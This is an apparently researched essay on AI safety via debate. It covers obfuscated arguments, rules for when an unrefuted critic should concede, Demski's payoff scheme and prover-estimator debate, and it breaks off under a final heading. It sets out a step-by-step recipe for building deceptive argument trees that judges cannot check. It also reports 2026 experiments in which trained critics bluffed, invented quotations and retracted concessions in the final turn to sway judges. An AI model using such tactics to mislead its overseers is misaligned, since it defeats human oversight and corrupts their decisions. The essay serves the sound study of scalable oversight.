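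Suppose *A* is true. Claims 1 and 2 are then true because both end in *A*. *G* is false because *A* is true and *F* is false. If *C* is true, claim 3 is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one, and claim 4 is true because its first part is false. If *C* is false, claim 3 is true and claim 4 is false.

Now suppose *A* is false. Then *G* is true, so claims 3 and 4 are true. If *B* is true, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true. If *B* is false, claim 1 is true and claim 2 is false.

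| *A* | The other statement that matters | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | *C* is true | Claim 3 |
| **True** | *C* is false | Claim 4 |
| **False** | *B* is true | Claim 1 |
| **False** | *B* is false | Claim 2 |

If the truth of each of the four claims is independent of the others, each has a 25 percent chance of being the false one.

The prover can repeat this split any number of times. A true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false one. Starting from a false claim, ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks ten at random has a 10/1,024 chance of finding it, or just under 1 percent. A critic that follows a single path and guesses at every split has a chance of about 0.1 percent.

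This takes the prover very little work. The debate follows only one path, so the prover needs one new statement per level, or ten in all. To find the flaw reliably, the critic would have to know whether each of the ten was true, so the method works only with statements whose truth the critic cannot determine.

Stating probabilities does not help the critic much. The critic can say that *A* and *G* are each 50 percent likely and, under rules that Barnes and Christiano added, that *G* has no chance of being true if *A* is true. This expresses exactly what the critic knows, but it earns only a small advantage in score. Suppose the debate ends at one of the 1,024 claims at random, and the critic gives that claim a 99.9 percent chance of being true while the prover gives it 99.99 percent. Under the logarithmic score from the previous section, the honest critic outscores the prover by about 0.001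 points on average. It gains about 2.3 points in the one debate out of 1,024 that reaches the false claim and loses slightly in all the others. Training would need a great many debates to detect such a small difference.

### Errors that hide in estimates

A prover can get the same effect in a counting debate like the one about the 1,024 receipts. In the receipts debate, the critic knew every true subtotal, so it could always choose a false one. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who know the exact count for one large range of numbers and can count small ranges exactly, but can only roughly estimate the counts for ranges in between.

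Suppose a dishonest prover gives a total that is 8 too high. It estimates the count for each half and divides the excess between them. The critic knows the total is wrong, but its estimates are too rough to show which half is wrong, so it has to guess. After ten splits, the debate reaches a range small enough to count. If each wrong count is 1 too high, only eight of the 1,024 small ranges contain an error, and the critic has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching one.

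Li and colleagues make the general point that finding the flawed subproblems may take far more computation than creating them.

### A composite number with unknown factors

Barnes and Christiano give another example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but proving that the number is not prime is easy.

A smaller number, 91, shows how this is possible. Fermat's little theorem implies that if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite. This calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13.

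In the debate, the honest side says that a test shows RSA-2048 is composite, and it supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest side says that the number has no prime factors. It splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it, and chooses *X* so that the two claims seem equally likely to be wrong.

The honest side knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If it could always tell which range contained a factor, it could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times. The dishonest side can also keep dividing the ranges until there are, for example, a million, of which at most two would contain a factor.

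The dishonest side can make the same complaint about the honest proof. It can say that one of the steps must be wrong, although it does not know which.

Barnes and Christiano do not believe debate would fail in this case. The dishonest argument looks suspicious because it relies on a problem that everyone knows to be hard. The honest side could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in its proof would be much easier than factoring the number. In the formula from the first section, the share of missed flaws *m* would be close to 0 for the honest proof and close to 1 for the dishonest argument. The lack of an objection would therefore be strong evidence for the honest proof but almost no evidence for the dishonest argument.

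A judge can use this only if the judge knows roughly how hard each argument is to check. In less formal subjects, the honest side may not know the difficulty either, or may know it from experience that it cannot explain to the judge. Even mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### Debates about physics between people

Barnes and Christiano's practical examples come from debates about physics questions like the one about the melting ice cube. The debaters knew more physics than the judges and had thought about the questions for longer. The team had earlier aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

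Many of the judges were online workers, and the first ones often seemed inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers therefore added a screening test and accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them. If a question was worded unclearly, the debaters could ask someone who did not see the debate what it meant.

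The researchers drew the arguments as trees, with the main question at the top and subquestions below it. Each question had an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the subquestions were supposed to support the dishonest answer to the question above. A tree contained a flaw if they didn't support it, or if one of the dishonest answers was obviously worse than the honest answer to the same question.

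Barnes and Christiano published dishonest trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without examining every question. Near the top of each tree, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

They built such trees with a less formal version of the logical construction:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
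2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would help your case if it were false and you could assume it anyway, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
5. Defend each of these two points in the same way.

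A debater who does this many times may end up defending a claim that happens to be true, which leaves the critic nothing to attack. Otherwise, it has collected many false claims that it can assume, and these make another false claim easy to defend.

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano also drew trees for honest arguments. Two of these trees had about 30 questions each when they were less than half complete. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement between the two sides was about 100 percent against 96 percent. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent confident to favor the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

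A third honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 questions, and only one branch had reached a point that a judge could settle. Elsewhere in the tree, the honest side would probably have lost because its author had not worked out which Wikipedia quotations could support its claim. An honest debater can therefore lose because of one badly supported step in an otherwise correct argument.

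These examples show that people can write arguments of this kind, but not how often the arguments succeed. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said, "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this." The team had written a number of such arguments and "eyeballed" them. She was pessimistic herself, but did not think others should necessarily accept the finding on this evidence.

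The most obvious missing measurement is how often experts can find the flaw in an argument they did not write. A reader suggested this test in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post and learned that nobody had done it systematically. Without it, we cannot tell whether the flaws were beyond any debater of similar ability or only beyond the few people who took part. The researchers also did not publish how often obfuscated arguments persuaded judges who would otherwise have chosen the right answer.

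A judge who knows a little about the subject may have some protection against these arguments that a complete outsider lacks. Barnes told Filan that she might be suspicious if one side in a debate about mechanics avoided a simpler argument about energy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which kinds of argument were reasonable.

### Why honest arguments look the same

Barnes and Christiano argue that a judge often cannot distinguish obfuscated arguments from long, honest arguments that depend on every step being right, so judges cannot simply reject the obfuscated ones.

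A dishonest critic can say that a correct argument of this kind must contain a mistake somewhere but is too large for anyone to find the mistake. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument says the same. In both debates, one side says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument, and the other says it is too high.

Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that a certain argument with 1,024 steps is entirely correct or that it contains one false step. If the judge checks *k* random steps and finds them all correct, the probability that the whole argument is correct becomes

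1/(1 + *m*), where *m* = 1 − *k*/1,024.

This is the same formula as for a silent challenger, because a random check is a challenge that misses the flaw in a share *m* of cases.

| Steps checked, all correct | Probability that the argument is correct |
|---|---|
| **0** | 50% |
| **10** | 50.2% |
| **512** | 66.7% |
| **971** | 95.1% |

A judge with time to check 971 steps does not need an elaborate debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that both debaters could then write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate human judgment could check them for flaws.

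Honest arguments can share the two features that might give an obfuscated argument away. The first is that the argument does not reflect how the debater reached its conclusion. An expert may have used a shortcut or an intuition that the judge would not accept, and then has to construct a longer argument for the judge. The second is that the argument is long and a single error would make it fail.

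The honest critic could instead start a debate about whether the argument is suspicious, for example because its approach seems needlessly messy. But that suspicion again rests on an expert's intuition that the judge cannot check, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a good argument.

Because of this symmetry, a rule that lets vague objections defeat obfuscated arguments will also let them defeat correct ones, unless the judge has further information. It is a separate question whether an honest debater who cannot give a more precise objection should have to concede.

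### Why limited debaters reach only MA

Obfuscated arguments weaken the original case for recursive debate. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real AI systems could come close to the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues, which covers arguments far too large for anyone to write down. A model might have efficient ways of thinking about a problem and could use them to spell out only the parts of the argument that a judge needed to see.

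This hope depends on the honest debater knowing which parts to unpack. Suppose an obfuscated argument splits in two at each of 40 levels, which gives about 1.1 trillion claims at the bottom, and one of them is false. A debater that can check a million claims has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. If there were only 1,024 claims, the same debater could check them all. Debate may therefore help a judge with arguments too long for a person to read, but only if they are small compared with the computing power available to the debaters.

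This is why Barnes and Christiano think that debaters with limited computing power reach only MA, named for Merlin, who writes a complete proof, and Arthur, who checks it. In the discussion below their post, a reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments first, then quote each other's text to show contradictions or unsupported statements. The reply was that this works only if the argument is short enough to write out. A debater whose working time grows at a reasonable rate with the size of the question can write only arguments of reasonable length, so the method reaches only MA.

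Better rules about ambiguous language do not remove the limit. Under a rule called cross-examination, the critic can question a copy of the prover saved earlier in the debate. The copy does not know which claim the critic later attacked, so it cannot tailor its answer. In theory, this lets perfect players settle all problems in NEXP, a class at least as large as PSPACE. But cross-examination works by forcing a dishonest prover to commit to one meaning for each statement. A prover that makes an obfuscated argument can commit to every detail and answer every question consistently, because it does not know where the flaw is either.

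Some of what a model has learned is particularly hard to defend in a debate. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gave the example of a rule of thumb that a model relies on because it worked throughout training. The model could in principle claim that the rule worked well on the first half of its training data and equally well on the second half, and let the critic challenge either claim. But neither debater can recall how the rule performed on each piece of data, so an honest model couldn't show that its rule is reliable, nor could an honest critic show that a bad rule is unreliable.

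The limit is less severe for arguments that stay correct unless many steps are wrong. For example, if an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are false, checking 50 random steps of a failed argument has at least a 99 percent chance of finding a false one. Barnes and Christiano say that one can trust such arguments, as well as those small enough for a search to find a single flaw, but they believe that many important decisions cannot be justified with either kind of argument. They suggest looking for types of argument in which debaters reliably find flaws, or for a different way to decide when to trust what a model has learned from data.

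### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still regard the problem as serious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random, and that ways to avoid the problem are under active research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. Part of that case is the claim that debate gives nearly the same result as fully expanding the debated argument would, and the paper identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way this claim could fail. Both papers cite the 2020 findings without testing them again.

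Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that in earlier protocols for recursive debate, a dishonest debater can use an efficient strategy that forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem in order to win. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't establish whether a model would learn such a strategy in training.

Recent experiments with AI models are more encouraging about debate in general. When Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to satisfy an AI judge on mathematics problems, the reward from the judge kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. However, these debates stayed within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described, because the critic could read the whole solution and any mistake was in a text of manageable length.

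*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compares debate with consultancy, in which only one AI argues before the judge. In results updated in June 2026, debate led to better judgments on programming, logic and mathematics tasks if the judge was capable enough. These results support the idea that a second debater helps a weaker judge, but they do not show what happens when the second debater knows that an answer is wrong and cannot find the mistake.

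In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a type of debate designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. The models settled into strategies that exploited one player's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. This is evidence about whether training finds the strategies that the theory recommends, not about how common obfuscated arguments are.

None of these experiments confirms or refutes the 2020 finding. A direct test would reward one model for defending false answers with long arguments, then count how often a second model of equal ability, told that the answer is false, finds the flaw. Researchers would also need to give the second model correct arguments to measure how often it reports flaws that don't exist.

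The results for AI models could differ from those for people in either direction. Models can check many more steps than a person in the same time, which would help an honest critic. But Barnes thought a debater could become good at writing obfuscated arguments with practice. Training would provide that practice if the rules gave the win to any argument in which nobody had shown a flaw.

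## Whether an honest debater without a refutation should have to concede

When a debate over a long argument ends without anyone showing a flaw, the rules can make the critic lose, make the prover lose, or leave the question undecided. The best choice depends partly on how often such arguments are correct and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose that 70 percent of the complex arguments that critics fail to refute are true, and that rejecting a true argument does 1 unit of harm and accepting a false one does 5. Leaving a question undecided also does some harm, because someone has to settle it another way or do without an answer. In the table, this harm is 0.4 units.

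| Default | Expected cost per argument | When this default is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic loses** (the judge accepts the argument) | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | More than 92% of unrefuted arguments are true |
| **Prover loses** (the judge rejects the argument) | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | Fewer than 40% are true |
| **Undecided** | 0.4 | Between 40% and 92% are true |

If the rules have to name a loser, it should be the prover, even though most of the arguments it defends are true. The critic should lose only if *p*, the share of unrefuted arguments that are true, is above 5/6, because only then is 5(1 − *p*) less than *p*.

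We can also express this threshold as the share of flaws the critic misses. In the first section's formula, where true and false claims start out equally common, a share of 70 percent means that the critic misses about 43 percent of the flaws. To reach five in six, the critic must miss fewer than one in five.

### How debaters adapt to the rule

The 70 percent depends on what the debaters have learned to do as well as on the arguments, and the rule affects what they learn in training. The estimates above don't account for this.

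If a critic who can't refute an argument loses by default, a prover with a false answer gains by obfuscating. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 unrefuted arguments, of which 700 are true and 300 are false. Training then teaches provers to obfuscate false answers that critics used to refute, which adds 400 false arguments to the unrefuted ones. Now only half of the unrefuted arguments are true. If accepting a false argument does 5 units of harm and accepting a true one does none, the expected harm of accepting an unrefuted argument has risen from 1.5 to 2.5.

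If the prover loses by default, a critic can win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere. It has no reason to look for the flaw, because a specific objection earns no more than a vague one. False arguments that it could have refuted therefore also go unrefuted. If there are 200 of these, the number of unrefuted arguments grows from 1,000 to 1,200 and the share that are true falls to 58 percent, even though the provers have not changed. The provers will also change in time. A prover whose true answer needs a long argument always loses with it, so it may learn to give a less accurate answer that it can defend briefly.

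An undecided result favors neither side, but it provides little training signal. If both debaters receive half a point, the reward is the same whether the argument was true or false. If nine in ten debates on hard questions end this way, only one in ten helps to train the models, and those are probably the easier ones. As with unfinished debates, half a point also gives a losing debater a reason to avoid a decision, which it can do here by creating confusion.

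One could instead give both debaters nothing when the judge remains confused. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on how to score debates, Abram Demski quotes an objection to this from Vojtech Kovarik. In Kovarik's example, a debater has noticed a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percent but would have a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge.

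Suppose the debater has an even chance of winning if it keeps quiet about the flaw. If it reports the flaw, it has a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge, and a 55 percent chance of winning if the judge isn't confused. Reporting therefore wins 0.9 × 0.55, or 49.5 percent of the time. If confusion counts as a draw worth half a win, reporting raises the debater's expected score from 0.5 to 0.545, so it reports the flaw. If confusion counts as a loss for both sides, reporting lowers its expected score to 0.495, so it keeps quiet.

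In the replies to the essay, Rohin Shah, who later worked on the debate experiments at Google DeepMind, suggested letting the judge answer "I don't know", with the reward either split or withheld. Demski doubted that this would make a short debate reliable, because debaters would produce the most convincing arguments they could, true or not. An undecided outcome helps only if the judge notices that it cannot decide, and a good obfuscated argument may leave the judge confident.

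There is little experimental evidence on draws. Kenton and colleagues mention preliminary runs that allowed draws, with results similar to or worse than training without a critic. They give no further details, so it is unclear whether the problem was the draws themselves or only how they were scored.

A developer therefore can't measure the share of true arguments under one rule and use it to choose another rule. The 70 percent figure might come from debaters who had never trained under a default-loss rule, or from critics who had to name an error to win. To compare the rules, the developer would have to train debaters under each one, then measure the mistakes on questions with known answers.

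### The case for forcing a concession

The simplest reason to make the critic concede is that debates have to end. Without a rule requiring this, a critic that has lost every specific point can keep saying it is not convinced. The judge would then have to decide how much weight to give this doubt, which is the kind of judgment that debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Forced concession also prevents a critic from winning with vague doubt. Anyone can say that a long argument probably contains a mistake, whether or not it does. If that were enough to win, the prover would have no defense short of going through every step with the judge. Requiring the critic to name a flawed step gives the judge something specific to check and gives the critic a reason to search carefully before conceding.

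The rule also gives every debate a winner, so every debate produces a training signal. When critics are good at finding errors, as in the circuit debate, the wrong side rarely wins.

### The case against

A rule that forces concession penalizes a debater who holds a true belief but cannot demonstrate it. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would let people learn anything a model knows, which means favoring the right answer whenever the model can find it efficiently. They distinguish what a model knows through step-by-step reasoning from what it knows by generalizing from data. Debate mainly tests the reasoning, so a critic that recognizes a wrong answer from experience may have no faulty step to point to.

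This matters most when the unproven belief is a warning. Barnes and Christiano argue that a model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should also tell people what those consequences are. Suppose a critic expects, from experience with similar plans, that a plan will do serious damage. Under forced concession, the critic loses unless it can find the error in a long argument that the plan is safe. Repeated losses would train it to withhold such warnings or to support them with an invented error.

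One experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that critics can classify solutions better than they can convince a judge of the correct verdict. The researchers froze the model that wrote the solutions and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to the mathematics problems. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from or its verdicts too hard to change.

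A critic's verdict can thus be informative even when its arguments fail to persuade. But the experiment does not show that the critic was unable to locate the errors, and the critic needed known answers to learn from, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to help with. A developer could test a critic's unexplained doubts on questions people can already answer, but would then have to assume the doubts were equally reliable on harder ones.

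An honest critic that believes a conclusion is false cannot truthfully say it accepts that conclusion, but the rules can give the prover the win without requiring the critic to concede. The critic would then say something like "I think there is a 90 percent chance that this conclusion is false, but I can't find the error." The judge at least learns that the argument is in doubt, and someone can examine it later.

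This no longer requires the critic to say something false, but the critic still has an incentive to invent an error. To keep the critic honest, the rules have to reward admitting ignorance at least as much as bluffing.

### Objecting that an argument is too complex to trust

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that an honest debater who cannot refute an argument should start a new debate about whether that argument is obfuscated. Instead of having to show that the argument contains a flaw, the debater would only have to show that its failure to find one is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

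This claim is much easier to support. With the penalties used above, and with true and false arguments equally common, the judge should reject an unrefuted argument if the critic would miss more than 20 percent of flaws. If an argument has 1,024 steps, one of them false, and the critic has time to check 100 at random, the critic will miss the false step about 90 percent of the time. A judge who knows nothing about the subject can follow that calculation.

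The prover will answer that experts do not check steps at random, and that a competent critic would go straight to the weak point. The dispute then turns on whether the critic should be expected to find a flaw if one exists. Barnes and Christiano describe three situations in which even an honest prover cannot persuade the judge that it should:

- The critic really would be unlikely to find a flaw.
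- The prover does not know whether the critic would find one.
- The prover knows that the critic would, but for a reason it cannot convey to the judge, such as an intuition built up from many examples.

A true argument can fall into any of these situations, and the complexity objection would then defeat it.

An honest critic has a similar problem. Barnes replied to the reader that a debate about suspicious arguments was the obvious next step, but that the critic might struggle to justify the reasons for suspicion to the judge, especially if they came from experience. Barnes added that an obfuscated argument succeeds as long as it looks normal to the judge, even if every expert would find it odd.

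The objection therefore works best when the judge can see the complexity without expert help, as in the factoring example. Li and colleagues have the critic show that small errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion, instead of appealing to experience.

Instead of leaving the debaters to argue about how often critics miss flaws, developers could estimate it by planting errors in correct arguments of the same kind and counting how many the critic finds. This test would probably overestimate how well the critic does against a dishonest prover, which can choose where to put its errors. Even so, if a critic missed half of the planted errors, the judge would have good reason not to rule against it for failing to identify a flaw.

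If the complexity objection succeeds, the rules still have to specify an outcome. Making the prover lose encourages it to find a shorter or more robust argument, which is reasonable if one exists. But some true conclusions may have no such argument, and an honest prover would then lose. Leaving the question undecided is fairer in these cases, but brings back the weak training signal.

### What it costs to concede

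In a zero-sum debate, a beaten debater does better by making up a reply than by conceding, since the debate might end with that reply. Demski proposed different payoffs so that a debater with nothing honest left to say would prefer to stop.

In his version, one side makes a proposal and the two sides then take turns. The debate ends with some probability after each turn, or when nobody has more to say. The judge assesses each new contribution as if nobody could answer it. If it seems to defeat the previous argument decisively, the player who made it gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. A player who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0 for that turn. The points add up over the debate, so a player who has been caught in one lie still loses points for the next.

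Demski illustrates this with someone who has found a $100 bill. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that bans pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. The judge is persuaded, so the first AI loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first AI then says that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge now sides with the first AI, which gains 1 point while the second loses 2. The second AI concedes, and both finish on −1. If it had conceded at the start, both would have finished on 0.

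To see when conceding pays, suppose that a beaten player can think of a reply that is false but would convince the judge. Let *p* be the probability that the debate ends immediately afterward, *r* the probability that the other player refutes the reply if the debate continues, and *L* the number of points a player loses when refuted. If the player would concede after a refutation, its expected score from the false reply is

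1 − *L*(1 − *p*)*r*.

Conceding right away scores 0. If the penalty *L* is 1, the expression is never negative, so the false reply is never worse than conceding, and it is better whenever the debate might end or the refutation might fail. Demski therefore sets the penalty at 2, which makes conceding the better choice if (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than one half.

The table shows the expected score from a false reply when the debate has a 10 percent chance of ending after each turn.

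| Chance that the other player refutes the reply | Penalty of 1 point | Penalty of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | +0.10 | −0.80 |
| **80%** | +0.28 | −0.44 |
| **50%** | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| **20%** | +0.82 | +0.64 |

With the larger penalty, a player should concede if the chance of a refutation is above about 56 percent. If half of all turns ended the debate, lying would be no worse than conceding even if a refutation were certain to follow in any debate that continued. The payoffs therefore favor conceding over lying only if debates usually continue and false replies usually get caught.

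These payoffs are an improvement for a critic that knows a conclusion is false but cannot find the flaw. It can stop and score 0 instead of taking a loss, so it has less reason to invent an error. But the false argument still stands, and the prover's opening proposal also scores 0 if nobody answers it, whether it is true or false. An unanswered obfuscated argument therefore scores the same as an unanswered honest one.

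Demski assumes that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. In the replies, Shah pointed out that the reasoning also requires debaters to be able to find that explanation. Obfuscated arguments have such an explanation, but the debaters can't find it.

Shah also objected that the penalty can silence a critic who does have a refutation. Suppose the prover makes a false argument and the critic sees the error, but the prover has an 80 percent chance of answering with another convincing falsehood. The critic faces the same calculation as a liar in the table. It would lose 0.44 points on average by challenging the argument, so it concedes and the false argument stands. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". He accepted that the chance of a successful dishonest answer would have to be below 50 percent in every case, which he called a high bar.

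Kovarik worries more broadly that any departure from zero-sum scoring gives the debaters a reason to go easy on each other. Demski accepts that this is a problem if convincing false replies are always available. The game then resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2. A player that does not trust its opponent may be wise to resign early. Honest players also resign early, because they have nothing to object to, so a developer who sees short debates cannot tell whether the players are honest or cautious. Short debates also give the models little practice in refuting lies.

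After this discussion, Demski added a note to the essay saying he had not given much of an argument for preferring his payoffs to zero-sum ones. If convincing false replies never run out, no scoring rule can single out honesty, including his. Shah argued that if they do run out, zero-sum scoring already favors the honest side.

His proposal still has one practical advantage. Both players can be honest, so developers who could detect lying inside a model could penalize every lie. In a standard debate, if the first player has given the best answer, the second has to argue for a worse one, so the same penalty might halt training.

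### What critics learned in the 2026 experiments

Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic only for attacking, so it got no reward for agreeing with a correct solution that the judge also accepted. They tried two sets of instructions. In one, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. In the other, they told the critic that if it found no error, it should not suggest that the solution was correct, because it might have missed a mistake, and should instead point the judge to the part that most needed checking.

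The instructions stopped making a difference as training went on. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Under both sets of instructions, it learned to point out missing steps in the solution and to quibble about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. Telling a critic to concede honestly evidently has little effect when the reward discourages conceding.

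The other model improved even though the critic seldom conceded. With the critic, the share of correct solutions peaked at about 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the known answers. This may be partly because the judge worked through each solution carefully and often gave quibbles little weight.

When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply restored its accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. The harm from penalizing concession therefore seems to depend heavily on whether someone can expose a false objection.

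Another team, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, ran a similar experiment in 2026 with easier mathematics problems and also found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to make spurious objections. When the critic had two turns, it learned to concede at first that the solution appeared correct, then withdraw the concession and condemn the solution in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

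Critics that are free to agree can make a judge more accurate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with each answer, and both debaters could win. Without training the models, they tested five pairs on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right answers as before.

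The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge tended to summarize its disagreement instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. If it is right, a critic that can say only that a flaw exists somewhere would be of limited use to such judges, because it gives them nothing to check. The models also had no reward to pursue, so the results don't show whether a critic would remain willing to agree after training.

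*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debates about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, in which each debater had to defend an assigned answer, true or false. Neither side could concede, so the judge always heard a case for the false answer, even when the debater had no good argument for it. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct after the debates. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although that decline could be due to chance.

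False objections can also make a judge less likely to believe true ones. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, generated many solutions and critiques and selected those that did best with the judge, as a cheap substitute for training. Adding a critic generally led to more accurate solutions, but selecting the critiques that the judge found most damaging made little further difference. To save money, the researchers had turned off the critic's private reasoning, so the judge could see it searching for errors. The critic often announced several flaws and withdrew each one before it reached a real flaw, and by then the judge was too suspicious to believe it.

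## Making the prover lose when neither side can find an error

A critic that can't find a flaw may still know roughly how likely each part of an argument is to be false. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses this knowledge. The critic, called the estimator, gives probabilities for the prover's subclaims and doesn't have to refute them. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can tell where an argument fails, the prover cannot reliably find a mistake in the estimates either, so it gets almost no reward.

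Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading the code but can tell from its structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to make the code credible.

### One round

Suppose the prover claims that a hospital will keep its power if the grid fails, and the estimator has given this claim a 60 percent chance of being true. The next round has six steps:

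1. The prover says whether 60 percent is too low, too high or about right. Here it says "too low".
2. The prover splits the claim into three subclaims, one for each emergency generator. Under a rule that both sides accept, the hospital keeps its power if at least two generators start.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each of the eight possible combinations of true and false subclaims. Suppose it thinks that each generator has an 80 percent chance of starting, independently of the others.
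4. A trusted random number generator draws one combination according to these probabilities. In this draw, the first and third generators start and the second does not, so the main claim counts as true.
5. The prover receives the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the earlier estimate, multiplied by a weight for the round. Before weighting, it gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It would have lost 0.6 if the draw had made the claim false. If it had said "too high", the gains and losses would be reversed, and "about right" earns nothing.
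6. The prover picks one generator for the next round, and the 80 percent estimate for that generator becomes the one in dispute.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Its new probabilities imply an 89.6 percent chance that at least two generators start, so the prover's expected reward is 0.896 − 0.6 = 0.296 before weighting. If the new probabilities had also implied 60 percent, the expected reward would have been zero whichever direction the prover chose. The prover therefore gains from a split only if it can predict which way the split will move the estimate.

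The debate opens with a similar bet. The prover answers the question, the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes, and a random draw comes out yes with that probability. The prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, perhaps by looking at the test log for the second generator. If the prover has said that 80 percent is too low and the log shows that the generator works, the prover gains 0.2. If the generator doesn't work, the prover loses 0.8. A copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for this claim, so the prover cannot tailor the evidence to the debate.

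### How stable an argument has to be

An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable. To define this exactly, let *z* be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and let *f*(*z*) be the answer to the main claim that follows from them. Let *z*′ be a random list in which each answer has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable at this step if

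P[*f*(*z*′) ≠ *f*(*z*)] ≤ *ρε*

for every *ε* above zero and every such random list, including lists in which several errors tend to occur together. In other words, errors in the subclaims can grow by a factor of at most *ρ* on their way to the main claim.

If all three generators work, *ρ* is 1.5, because two would have to fail together to cut the power. If the chance of that is 30 percent, the three individual failure probabilities add up to at least 60 percent, so at least one of them must be 20 percent or more. If the hospital needed all three generators, *ρ* would be 3, because failure probabilities of only 10 percent each could add up to a 30 percent chance of losing power. In general, a true claim that depends on all of its *q* subclaims has a *ρ* of *q*.

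### Why later rounds count for more

A dishonest estimator might deny a true claim and then spread its error thinly over the subclaims. To prevent this, the rules multiply the weight by *ρ* after each round.

Suppose *ρ* is 4 and the debate has two splits before the judge decides. The weights are 1/64 for the opening bet, 1/16 for the first split, 1/4 for the second and 1 for the judge's decision. If the claim is true and the estimator honestly gives it a probability of 100 percent, the prover earns only 1/64. If the estimator reports 36 percent instead, it saves 0.64/64 = 0.01 on the opening bet.

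The honest prover now says "too low" and keeps choosing the subclaim with the largest error. Since the argument is stable, an error of 0.64 in the main claim can match the next set of estimates only if some subclaim has an error of at least 0.16. That error in turn requires one of at least 0.04 one level down. The estimator can stop lying at any stage, but the penalty is the same whenever it does.

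| When the estimator's error comes to light | Size of the error | Weight | Prover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the first split** | 0.64 | 1/16 | 0.04 |
| **At the second split** | 0.16 | 1/4 | 0.04 |
| **When the judge decides** | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The estimator saves 0.01 by lying but loses at least 0.04. If every round had a weight of 1/64, it would save 0.01 at the start and lose only about 0.0006 at the end, so it would do better by lying.

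### Ten subclaims and one hidden falsehood

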